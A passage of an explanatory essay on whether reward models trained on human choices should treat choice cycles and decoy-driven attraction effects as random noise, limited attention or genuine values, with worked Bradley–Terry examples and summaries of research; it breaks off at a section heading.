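# Whether a reward model should treat choice cycles and attraction effects as noise or as values

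## What a reward model assumes about choices, and how people break it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on people's choices between outputs, then use its scores to train the system. This method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is useful for judgments that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or which of two poems is better. Most reward models rest on the assumption that a person values each output at one stable score and chooses according to those scores, apart from some random variation.

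Psychologists and economists have long reported choices that do not fit a fixed score for each option. A person may choose in a cycle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. Adding an option that almost nobody wants can also change which of two others people pick. A developer who trains a reward model on such choices can treat them as noise around a real score or as information about what people value, and this decision changes the resulting reward.

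### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a well-documented early case, InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations written by human labelers. Labelers then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. They removed the last layer of a language model and trained it to give each output a single number, so that the output the labeler preferred in a pair tended to get the higher number. In the last step, they trained GPT-3 further with that number as the reward.

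Although the details have changed since, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes the standard approach as training a reward model on pairwise comparisons and then applying reinforcement learning. Lambert says in his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps only which output the labeler chose.

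To get from pairs to scores, a developer needs a rule for how scores produce choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 (he called the scores "playing strengths") and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. If A has score $s_A$ and B has score $s_B$, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

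An equivalent form is easier to work with. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice, and under Bradley–Terry the logarithm of the odds is simply the difference of the scores:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = s_A - s_B$$

If two outputs have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a score difference of 1, the higher-scoring output has about a 73% chance, and with a difference of 2, about 88%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The model also allows for ordinary inconsistency. If a labeler picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday, that isn't evidence against the model, since a score difference of 1 already implies that about 27% of choices go to the lower-scoring output.

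Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that *n* options form *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability, while the model's scores supply only *n*−1 free numbers. With ten outputs, nine numbers must produce 45 probabilities. Using so few numbers lets a reward model predict choices between outputs that nobody has compared, but it also means that no set of scores can produce most conceivable patterns of choice.

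### The consistency conditions

The terms economists use for such patterns predate reward models. A menu is the set of options available to the chooser at one time. A choice function is a rule that gives, for every possible menu, the one option the person picks. For example, it might give tea from {tea, coffee} and coffee from {coffee, water}. Four conditions on choices matter here.

| Condition | What it requires | A breach |
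|---|---|---|
| Weak axiom of revealed preference | If you pick A from a menu that contains B, you never pick B from a menu that contains A. | You pick soup from a short menu with salad on it, and salad from a long menu with soup on it. |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C. | You take tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | Your choice between two options does not depend on what else is on the menu. | You choose chicken over fish, then switch to fish when you hear that there is also steak. |
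| Regularity | Adding an option never raises the probability that you pick an existing one. | You buy the cheaper of two wines 40% of the time, and 50% of the time once the shop stocks a third. |

For a person who makes one definite pick from every possible menu, the weak axiom and IIA are equivalent. These conditions matter because such choices satisfy IIA exactly when the person always picks the highest available option in a single ranking, a result stated in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008). Without IIA, even the order of the questions can change the choice. Someone who picks A from {A, B, C} but B from {A, B} may end up with B if the questioner first asks whether she wants C and then offers the other two.

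A cycle also breaks IIA if the person chooses from all three options as well as from each pair. Suppose she takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and then picks A from the full menu. IIA requires her to pick A from {A, C} too, but she picked C. Picking B from the full menu would conflict with her choice of A from {A, B}, and picking C would conflict with her choice of B from {B, C}.

People's choices vary from one occasion to the next, so IIA has a probabilistic version, which requires that the relative odds of choosing two options not depend on the rest of the menu. The natural extension of Bradley–Terry to larger menus makes each option's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score. This extension satisfies probabilistic IIA, which Fang and colleagues identify with an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. In a standard counterexample to IIA, a commuter drives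 half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. She still drives half the time but splits her bus trips evenly between the two colours, so the odds of car against red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. Her choices violate IIA, though few people would consider them a mistake.

Regularity, the weaker condition, holds in the blue bus example because adding the blue bus made no existing option more popular. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted.

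### A cycle in numbers

Take one person who compares three outputs many times over. She picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. This is a majority cycle, meaning that she makes each of the three choices more than half the time over repeated trials. The log odds of a 70% choice are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the scores would have to satisfy three equations:

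$$s_A - s_B = 0.85, \qquad s_B - s_C = 0.85, \qquad s_C - s_A = 0.85$$

The left-hand sides sum to zero, but the right-hand sides sum to about 2.54 (before rounding), so no three numbers can satisfy the equations. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains the general result that a set of log odds has an exact Bradley–Terry reward if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

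If the first two equations held, A would be 1.69 above C and she would choose A over C about 84% of the time, but she does so 30% of the time.

A fitting procedure will still return scores, and they will be equal if the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves such data unchanged. Because every option sometimes beats every other, a classical result that Fang and colleagues report guarantees a unique best fit (up to the constant). That fit must also be unchanged by the renaming, so all three options get the same score. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for someone with no opinion about the options, and training a system on these scores does not favour one output over another.

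Bradley–Terry can also fail when there is no cycle. If our chooser took A over C 60% of the time instead of 30%, her majority choices would be transitive, but the log odds around the loop would still add up to about 1.29 instead of the zero the model requires. Cycles are the more obvious violation because no set of scores can get even the direction of all three preferences right.

Reports of people choosing in cycles go back at least to experiments Amos Tversky published in 1969, which *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites among its documented cases. Lambert, writing a teaching summary rather than reporting measurements, argues that essentially all the axioms behind a single score fail for human labels, since preferences drift, depend on framing and can become intransitive when the options are complex. A single cycle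 is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because deciding the three pairwise choices among three options by fair coin tosses produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Tests for random error therefore need repeated choices.

### An attraction effect in numbers

In the second illustrative case, a person chooses many times between a short answer to a question (the competitor) and a longer one that covers more (the target). She picks the target 40% of the time. We then add a third answer (the decoy), which is as long as the target but covers less. The decoy is clearly worse than the target, but it still covers more than the competitor. She never picks the decoy, but she now picks the target 55% of the time.

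The rise from 40% to 55% violates regularity, and therefore IIA. In Bradley–Terry terms, the log odds of target against competitor rose from about −0.41 to about +0.20, so the score difference would have to be negative without the decoy and positive with it. Under the extended model, a decoy that nobody chose would have left the shares at 40% and 60%, and one that took 5% of the choices would have reduced them proportionally, to 38% and 57%.

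Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) established the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two numbers. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70, and the decoy cost $1.80 but was rated only 40. Other versions used different decoys, but the target always beat the decoy outright and the competitor never did.

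The target's share was 9.2 percentage points higher on average among students who saw a decoy than when no decoy was present, and it rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. It also depended on which dimension the decoy was worse on. Decoys that were markedly worse than the target on the target's weak dimension, like the beer with a rating of 40, added about 13 points. Decoys that were worse only on the target's strong dimension, such as a beer of the same quality at a higher price, added about 4.

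To model an individual's values, we need to know whether a decoy changes the same person's choice, and the evidence for that was weaker. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. In 69 cases a student switched from the target to the competitor when the decoy was removed, and in 40 cases a student switched the other way. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers left out choices of the decoy itself (about 2% of the total), but only marginally so when they counted those choices as losses for the target. Huber and colleagues attributed the weak effect to students repeating their earlier answers, which is plausible. Still, the 40 contrary switches show how often people switch for reasons other than the decoy, and the excess in the predicted direction was 29 choices out of 552.

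### What the format of the data can reveal

A dataset of two-option choices can show a cycle but not an attraction effect, which is a difference between what someone picks from two options and what she picks when a third is added. To find an attraction effect, an experimenter has to offer the same pair in menus of different sizes. Pairwise data also can't violate the weak axiom if the person answers each pair consistently, because the axiom compares choices from menus that share at least two options, and two different pairs share at most one.

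By contrast, a labeler who ranks four outputs cannot report a cycle, since any ranking is transitive. But the outputs she sees together may well affect one another's places in the ranking. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labelers rank up to nine outputs, then split the rankings into pairs. Those pairs could therefore carry the influence of a decoy, which the reward model has no way to represent because it scores each output using only the prompt and that output.

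Then there is the question of whose choices they are. Most datasets pool many labelers, and pooling can create a cycle that nobody has. The example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Three voters rank three options:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, and voters 2 and 3 rank C above A. The majority preference forms a cycle, two to one each time, though every voter's own ranking is transitive. In a pooled dataset, each of these majority preferences would appear in 67% of choices, which is hard to distinguish from the single person's 70% cycle above. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to know which labeler made each choice, and each labeler has to have compared all three pairs.

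The mixture is common in practice. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the remaining 27% must come from stable differences of opinion, and some from people who would not agree with their own answers a week later. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists cycles and disagreement between annotators as separate violations of Bradley–Terry. It also reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences in a mixed group, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more outputs. A cycle in pooled choices raises the problem of how much weight each person's view should get, which belongs to voting theory. A cycle in one person's choices is a different problem, because disagreement between people cannot explain it.

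### Four readings of an inconsistent choice

Consistency is a poor guide to value, so trusting consistent choices and discarding the rest doesn't solve the problem. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a manager who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and always takes the one on top, without reading either. An observer would infer that the manager prefers one candidate to the other, when the manager only prefers whichever file is on top. Similarly, a labeler's habit of favouring familiar formats or concise answers can fit Bradley–Terry scores perfectly, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* notes, without being a considered judgement of quality. What we can infer about value from a choice depends on what produced it, and inconsistent choices have four main possible causes.

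The choice may be an error, meaning that the person has a stable score for each answer but her picks deviate from those scores at random. If so, a developer should keep one score per answer and collect more data so that the errors average out.

She may instead have run short of attention or computation. Seeing that the target beats the decoy is much easier than comparing a short answer with a thorough one, and Huber and colleagues suggested that a person who wants to save effort might rely on the easier comparison. The right reward would then match what she would choose after considering everything, which might agree with the 40%, the 55% or neither.

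Alternatively, she may have preferred the target all along but been unable to justify picking it. The decoy gives her a justification, because the target is clearly better than the decoy. If so, her choices from the larger menu are better evidence of her preference, and the target should get a higher reward than the competitor, even though she rejected the target in 60% of the two-option choices.

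Or the comparison may be part of what she values. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish, so she becomes more likely to order a given dish when a more expensive one is added to the menu. Her choice isn't a mistake, but no score attached to the dish alone can describe it. A reward that did would have to take the menu as an input. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) presents ranking functions of this kind, in which an item's score depends on the items around it. Such a function could rank the competitor first among two answers and the target first among three, and treat both rankings as correct.

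## The case for treating inconsistency as random error

People often hesitate between two answers of similar quality, and their pick may depend on their mood or on which sentence caught their eye. The best argument for treating inconsistent choices as random error is that such variation produces cycles very easily, so a cycle alone needs no other explanation.

A person who compares three equally good answers in pairs, settling each comparison with a coin flip, will choose in a cycle 25% of the time. The three flips have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely results. Six of them match the six possible rankings of the answers, and the other two are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). With four answers there are six comparisons and 64 possible results. Only 24 of these match a ranking, so 62.5% contain a cycle.

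Cycles are still common when she has a slight preference. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model describes her choices exactly and the three scores are evenly spaced. If neighbouring scores are 0.5 apart, one round of three comparisons produces a cycle about 21% of the time. This falls to 13% with a gap of 1 and 3% with a gap of 2. She has no cyclic preference in any of these cases, and the cycles would disappear if she compared each pair many times and we counted only her majority choices.

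### What noise can do to repeated choices

In the simplest noise model, a person has one fixed ranking and errs less than half the time on each pair. Her error rate can differ between pairs, and we'd expect it to be higher for options she values almost equally. Bradley–Terry is a special case, provided no two scores are equal. Because she chooses the higher-ranked option in each pair more than half the time, her majority choices follow the ranking and can't form a cycle. The model therefore rules out even a cycle in which she makes each choice only 51% of the time.

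The ranking itself may also vary. Someone may care more about brevity on one occasion and more about detail on the next. Regenwetter and Dana quote Tversky's 1969 suggestion that inconsistent choices reflect "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process". In a mixture model, a person draws a ranking from some distribution each time she chooses, then follows it without error.

A mixture of rankings can produce a majority cycle, but only a weak one. Consider the three statements "A ranks above B", "B ranks above C" and "C ranks above A". Any single ranking makes at most two of them true, because all three together would be a cycle. The average number of true statements across the mixture is therefore also at most two, and that average is the sum of the three choice probabilities:

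$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2$$

If she makes each of the three choices 65% of the time, the probabilities sum to 1.95, and a mixture of rankings can explain her choices. For example, 90% of the time she might draw at random from Condorcet's three rankings, which gives each choice a probability of 2/3, and the other 10% of the time from all six rankings, which gives each choice a probability of 1/2. At 70% each, the sum is 2.10, and no mixture of rankings can explain her choices.

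Neither model is simply a looser version of the other:

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | One ranking with errors | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 65% | 1.95 | Impossible | Possible |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.10 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 2.20 | Possible | Impossible |

The last row could describe someone who ranks A above B and B above C but finds A and C hard to compare, perhaps because they differ in more ways. Her majority choices are transitive, so an analyst who relied on the sum alone would wrongly conclude that she has no stable ranking.

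The two sources of noise can also occur together. Birnbaum contrasts the mixture approach with a model in which a person has one true set of preferences throughout a block of trials but makes random errors, and may have different preferences in the next block. If those preferences always form a ranking, and each pair has its own error rate that doesn't depend on the current ranking, errors can only move a choice percentage towards 50%. The underlying rankings would therefore have to produce at least 70% for each of the three choices to yield an observed 70% for all three, which the inequality rules out.

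Mixtures make the case for transitive preferences much stronger. Regenwetter and Dana report that results from many studies designed to elicit intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences. Mixtures give less support to the claim that the variation is *error*. In the 65% cycle, the person has no single ranking for her choices to deviate from. She may have wanted different things on different days and chosen correctly each time. A Bradley–Terry fit ties the three options, as it does for the 70% cycle, and more data would only confirm the tie.

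### Why random error cannot produce an attraction effect

Random utility models extend this idea to larger menus. On each occasion the person draws a value for every option, from a distribution that does not depend on the menu, and picks the option with the highest value. All such models satisfy regularity, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Whenever the target has the highest value among the target, competitor and decoy, it also has the highest value among the target and competitor.
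2. So the probability of picking the target from the larger menu is at most the probability of picking it from the smaller one.

The same argument works for any option and any menu, however large the errors are, whatever distribution they follow and whether or not they are correlated across options. In the earlier example, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 40% to 55%, but under any random utility model the share would have stayed at 40% or fallen. An attraction effect therefore cannot be error around values that don't depend on the menu.

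A defender of random error could reply that people choose more carelessly from longer menus, but this can't explain a reversal if carelessness affects all options alike. Carelessness would bring the shares of the target and competitor closer together, which might explain a small gain for the less popular one, but the better option would stay ahead in every menu. In our example, the competitor wins 60% to 40% without the decoy and loses 45% to 55% with it.

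### Softmax rules out more than random error does

The usual noise model for menus of three or more is softmax, the natural extension of Bradley–Terry to larger menus. It satisfies probabilistic IIA because dividing one option's probability by another's cancels everything else on the menu:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_B}} = e^{s_A - s_B}$$

Random utility models don't have to satisfy IIA, so some can describe the commuter with the red and blue buses. Softmax can't, because it assumes that each option gets an independent error drawn from a Gumbel distribution. The errors for two near-identical answers aren't independent, since a person who likes one today will usually like the other.

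In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show how this can lead a reward model to favour the responses that fewer people want. Suppose 60% of people prefer informative answers, 40% prefer concise ones, and everyone is indifferent between answers of the same kind. If the menu holds two informative answers and one concise answer, each informative answer gets 30% of the choices and the concise one gets 40%. Softmax can match these shares only by scoring the concise answer ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher. With one answer of each kind, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the informative answer correctly scores about 0.41 higher.

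The error grows as the AI system gets better at producing what most people want, because the popular answers then split the vote. Xu and colleagues prove a general version for menus of three or more. By their formula, if a system produces the popular kind of answer 80% of the time and people choose from menus of four, training on enough data drives the system to the unpopular kind whenever fewer than about 66% of people prefer the popular one.

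They also tested this on a real reward model, using answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the human choosers and was instructed to favour an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. When each training menu held one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each menu held one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The simulated choosers still picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each was picked roughly 23% of the time, while the concise answer was picked 30% of the time.

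This result comes from a single question and simulated choosers, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. In standard reward learning, the failure also requires menus of at least three options, so it doesn't arise with the usual pairwise datasets. Some other training methods fail even on pairs. One is inclusive learning, which uses the language model's own probability for an answer as its reward. Xu and colleagues calculate that if 60% of people prefer an answer with 10 equivalent wordings to one with 100, the trained system gives the preferred answer only about 13% of the time.

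These choosers disagree with one another, but none of them has a choice cycle or is swayed by a decoy. The problem is that the noise model is too narrow. So a developer who attributes a violation of IIA to random error may be right about the error and still get the wrong scores from softmax.

### Removing the comparisons that don't fit

If cycles come from random error, a developer can average repeated judgements and also check comparisons against one another. If A beats B and B beats C, a judgement that C beats A is suspect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this in *Voting with the Graph* to clean up judgements made by language models, which many developers now use in place of human labelers.

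In Liu and colleagues' method, an AI judge compares every pair of outputs in a group for the same prompt, and each verdict other than a tie becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser. They aim to keep the largest set of arrows that contains no cycle. Finding it exactly is computationally hard for large groups, so they build an approximate ranking. They move outputs that nothing beats to the front and outputs that beat nothing to the back, and when neither kind is left they take the output with the most wins minus losses. They then delete every arrow that runs against the ranking. An output's reward is its wins minus its losses among the arrows that remain.

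Liu and colleagues' justification assumes that a true ranking exists and that each judgement matches it independently with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. If the judge wrongly places the worst output above the best, each output in between completes a cycle when the judge has compared it correctly with both, which happens with probability *p*². A correct judgement can only be part of a cycle if another judgement is wrong. Serious errors therefore appear in roughly *p*/(1−*p*) times as many cycles as correct judgements, or nine times as many when *p* is 0.9. In simulations with 8 to 12 outputs, 85% of the deleted judgements were errors, against about 20% for random deletion. But the simulations made the same assumptions about noise, so they don't test whether those assumptions hold for real judges.

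On groups of four outputs, the rate of cycles ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, far below the 62.5% that coin flips would give. Ignoring ties, a judge that erred at random on 2 or 3% of comparisons would produce about as many cycles. So would a judge with a stable cycle in one group out of fifteen, and the rates alone don't distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that outputs with different strengths can produce genuine cycles, in which case their method may delete valid preferences.

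The gains in the trained systems were small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.9 when trained with the filter and 51.6 when trained with unfiltered win rates. Scores from repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of about 1 point. AI models both labeled the training data and judged the benchmark, so the results are about noise in AI judges and aren't evidence about why people choose in cycles.

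The filter is also least reliable in the simplest case. When three outputs form a cycle, deleting any one of the three judgements breaks it, and nothing in the judgements gives a reason to delete one rather than another. The deletion still ranks one output first and another last, although all three have the same raw win rate.

### Finding the ranking with the fewest swaps

Economists have a version of this idea that works for menus of any size. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) look for the ranking closest to a person's choices. For each choice, they count the options on the menu that a candidate ranking places above the one she picked, which is the number of swaps needed to move her pick to the top. They average this count over all her choices and take the ranking with the lowest average as their estimate of her preference. This lowest average also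 measures how inconsistent she is, and a high value is a reason to trust the ranking less.

Counting swaps reflects how bad a mistake is. If a person usually follows a ranking of ten options but once picks the second best from the full menu, that choice adds one swap, while picking the worst adds nine. A method that only counts how many choices to discard would treat both mistakes alike. With two-option menus, each choice adds either one swap or none, so minimising swaps means contradicting as few comparisons as possible. Liu and colleagues' filter is also designed to do this.

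For the 70% cycle, the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B tie for first place. In the attraction effect example, the answer depends on how often the developer shows each menu. If the person sees the two menus equally often, ranking the competitor first requires swaps in 40% of the two-option choices and 55% of the three-option choices, for a total of 0.95. Ranking the target first requires swaps in 60% and 45%, for a total of 1.05, so the competitor ranks first. But if she sees the three-option menu more than twice as often as the two-option menu, the target ranks first. Since nothing about her has changed, it is hard to regard either ranking as her true preference.

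According to Apesteguia and Ballester, the method recovers the true ranking if, for every two options, the person picks the better one more often than the worse one across all menus that contain both. They prove that this condition holds when she adds independent errors of the same kind to the value of each option, even if those errors are larger on some menus than others. It also holds when she usually picks the best option but sometimes picks another at random. Lu and Netzer extend the method to consumers choosing how much of each good to buy, and find that some models of imperfect choice meet the required condition and others violate it.

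An important exception is a person who doesn't notice every option. Suppose she prefers A to B and always picks the better of the options she has noticed, but she notices B every time and A only 30% of the time. She then picks B 70% of the time. Both the ranking with the fewest swaps and a Bradley–Terry fit would put B first, and collecting more of the same choices would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

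## The case for treating it as limited attention and computation

On the limited-attention view, many inconsistent choices come from people who have stable values but overlook options they would prefer, misjudge options or stop thinking early. The size of these errors depends on the options presented. To infer from such choices what people would choose after a full evaluation, the developer needs a model of these errors.

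### Preferences behind a mistake

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early model of this kind around a simulated agent, Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, but it runs past a donut shop, where she stops to eat. Her route is odd whichever place she prefers, because an identical donut shop was closer to where she started.

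Evans and colleagues explain the route with hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1+*kd*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* = 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so $100 now looks better. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on day 30. In the same way, Alice prefers the cafe from a distance and the donut when the shop is next to her.

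To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues define many possible agents, each with its own tastes, beliefs, impatience and level of random error, and calculate how likely each would be to take the observed route. In one test, the agent ate at a donut chain twice and at the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency implies that the agent prefers donuts. Their model, which includes it, gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe, partly because the agent went to the cafe by a longer route that avoided the donut shop.

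Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this doesn't rule out an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply count meals. A few choices are rarely enough to identify one explanation. In another experiment, people with no background on the agent explained routes like Alice's more often by a plain preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open, than by temptation.

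### Mistakes as a sensible use of limited resources

Evans and colleagues had to write each kind of mistake into their model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a list of known biases may leave out important ones. Learning the biases from data is also hard, because without some constraint on the possible errors, the same choices are consistent even with a person trying to get what she wants least.

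Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality as the constraint, which assumes that people make good use of limited time, attention and computing power. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A modeller can build this in by assuming in advance that long computations and complicated plans are less likely, so that a failed plan still counts as evidence of what the person was aiming for. They say that this may avoid the identification problem, but it can do so only if people ration their attention sensibly. Caplin and Dean's *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* offers some support from simple experiments, in which subjects adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory predicts. It also shows that choice data can reveal only a limited amount about the cost of attention.

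Resource rationality changes what a reward model should aim at. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues associate a person's preferences with how she would act if she were more thoughtful, reflective and informed, and they give more weight to decisions she has thought about for longer.

### Attention as a multiplier

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* turns this idea into a formula for pairwise choices. Let $R_A$ be the value the chooser would put on A after taking in everything relevant. The log odds of picking A over B are then

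$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

Here $\beta_{AB} \ge 0$ is the attention she gives to this comparison. The default $\eta_{AB}$ covers whatever sways her regardless of the answers' value, such as their order or a familiar format. If every default is zero and attention is the same for every pair, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry with all scores multiplied by a constant.

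The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which a person chooses how much to find out before she decides. She maximises her expected payoff minus a penalty proportional to the amount of information she acquires. The solution gives log odds of the form above, with attention equal to one divided by the penalty per unit of information. So attention is higher where the relevant difference is easier to see. The theory yields the exact formula only under special conditions, and the paper otherwise treats it as a simplified model that the theory motivates.

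A near-even split can reflect either a small difference in value or a large difference that got little attention. Suppose one pair of answers differs in value by 0.2 and gets attention of 1, while another differs by 4 and gets attention of 0.05. The second pair might be a sound argument and a fluent one with a serious but well-hidden flaw. Multiplying the value difference by attention gives log odds of 0.2 for both pairs, so the better answer wins 55% of the time in each. Bradley–Terry therefore gives both pairs the same small score difference.

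Low attention also makes labels much less informative. The paper's lower bound implies that a developer needs at least 82 labels to tell, with at most a 5% chance of error, which answer in the second pair is better, even if she knows the size of the difference and the level of attention. With attention of 1, a single label would be enough, since it would be right 98% of the time. For small differences, halving attention quadruples the minimum number of labels, and with zero attention no number is enough. The paper therefore recommends being suspicious of near-even splits on safety-relevant pairs, and it measures oversight methods by whether they raise attention on the comparisons that matter.

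### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can distort a Bradley–Terry fit even when the chooser picks the better option more than half the time in every comparison. In the paper's example, the true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and there are no defaults. The table uses one of the scales at which the paper says the result holds.

| Choice | True difference | Attention | Log odds | How often she makes it | Bradley–Terry prediction |
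|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

B and C might be two versions of the same answer, with an obvious mistake in C, while A takes a different approach that is hard to compare with either. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. It therefore ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and wins most direct comparisons with B.

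With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total wins. It ranks B above A because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. B gets ahead by beating C in the only easy comparison.

Apesteguia and Ballester's method does better here. The ranking A-B-C contradicts about 31% of the choices and B-A-C about 37%, so minimising swaps puts A first. When there are no defaults, each majority goes to the better option however much attention varies, so we can infer the true ranking from the majorities, but not how far apart the options are. In this example, the choices would be the same if A were ahead of B by 1, or by 100 with correspondingly less attention.

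### A cycle from stable values

Without defaults, the majorities in this model reveal the ranking, so they can't form a cycle. Defaults make a cycle easy to produce. Suppose the true values are still 2, 1 and 0, and C has attractive formatting that adds 0.85 to its log odds against either rival.

- A against B: attention is 0.85, so the log odds for A are 0.85 × 1 = 0.85.
- B against C: attention is 1.7, so the log odds for B are 1.7 × 1 − 0.85 = 0.85.
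- C against A: attention is zero, so only the formatting counts, and the log odds for C are 0.85.

Log odds of 0.85 correspond to a choice probability of 70%, so this is the 70% cycle that neither a fixed ranking with errors nor a mixture of rankings could explain. The chooser has stable values and a stable weakness for formatting, and she fails to evaluate one of the three pairs. On this account, A should get the highest reward and C the lowest, rather than the three-way tie that Bradley–Terry returns.

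The choices alone don't show which answer is best, because the account gives the same choice probabilities if C is the best answer and B the well-formatted one, or if B is the best and A the well-formatted one. Someone could look at the answers to see which is better formatted, but that evidence comes from outside the choices.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that, for any option values and any levels of attention, the formula reproduces the data exactly if each default is set to the observed log odds minus attention times the difference in value. So comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, and neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind would change that. For example, the 70% cycle is compatible with every ranking of A, B and C.

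### What response times and gaze add

The paper reports excess cyclic structure in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI answers, but pooling different people's votes could produce this without any lapse of attention. To examine attention more closely, the paper uses an existing dataset by Tavares and colleagues. Across 31,854 trials, 25 participants saw two rotated bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the right answers are known, and they recorded each choice, its response time and where the participant looked.

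Sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between participants. When one bar was better by a single step, the estimated slopes imply that the least sensitive participant would pick it about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Attention, eyesight and effort could each explain some of this variation, and the formula combines them in one multiplier.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is small per trial but far more than the choice carried. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times could therefore help separate near-ties from differences that people failed to see, and annotation platforms often record them already.

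They also complicate the advice to give more weight to longer deliberation. The slow choices in this study were the ones where the options differed least, so a developer who simply gave slow labels more weight would rely most on those comparisons.

Gaze behaved like a default in that, for a given difference between the bars, each extra second looking at one of them was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, roughly the effect of one full step of quality. But participants may have looked longer at a bar because they were already leaning towards it. The angle of a bar is also a matter of fact, so the study shows how people fall short of a right answer, but not that a right answer exists when they compare two poems.

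### Options the chooser never considered

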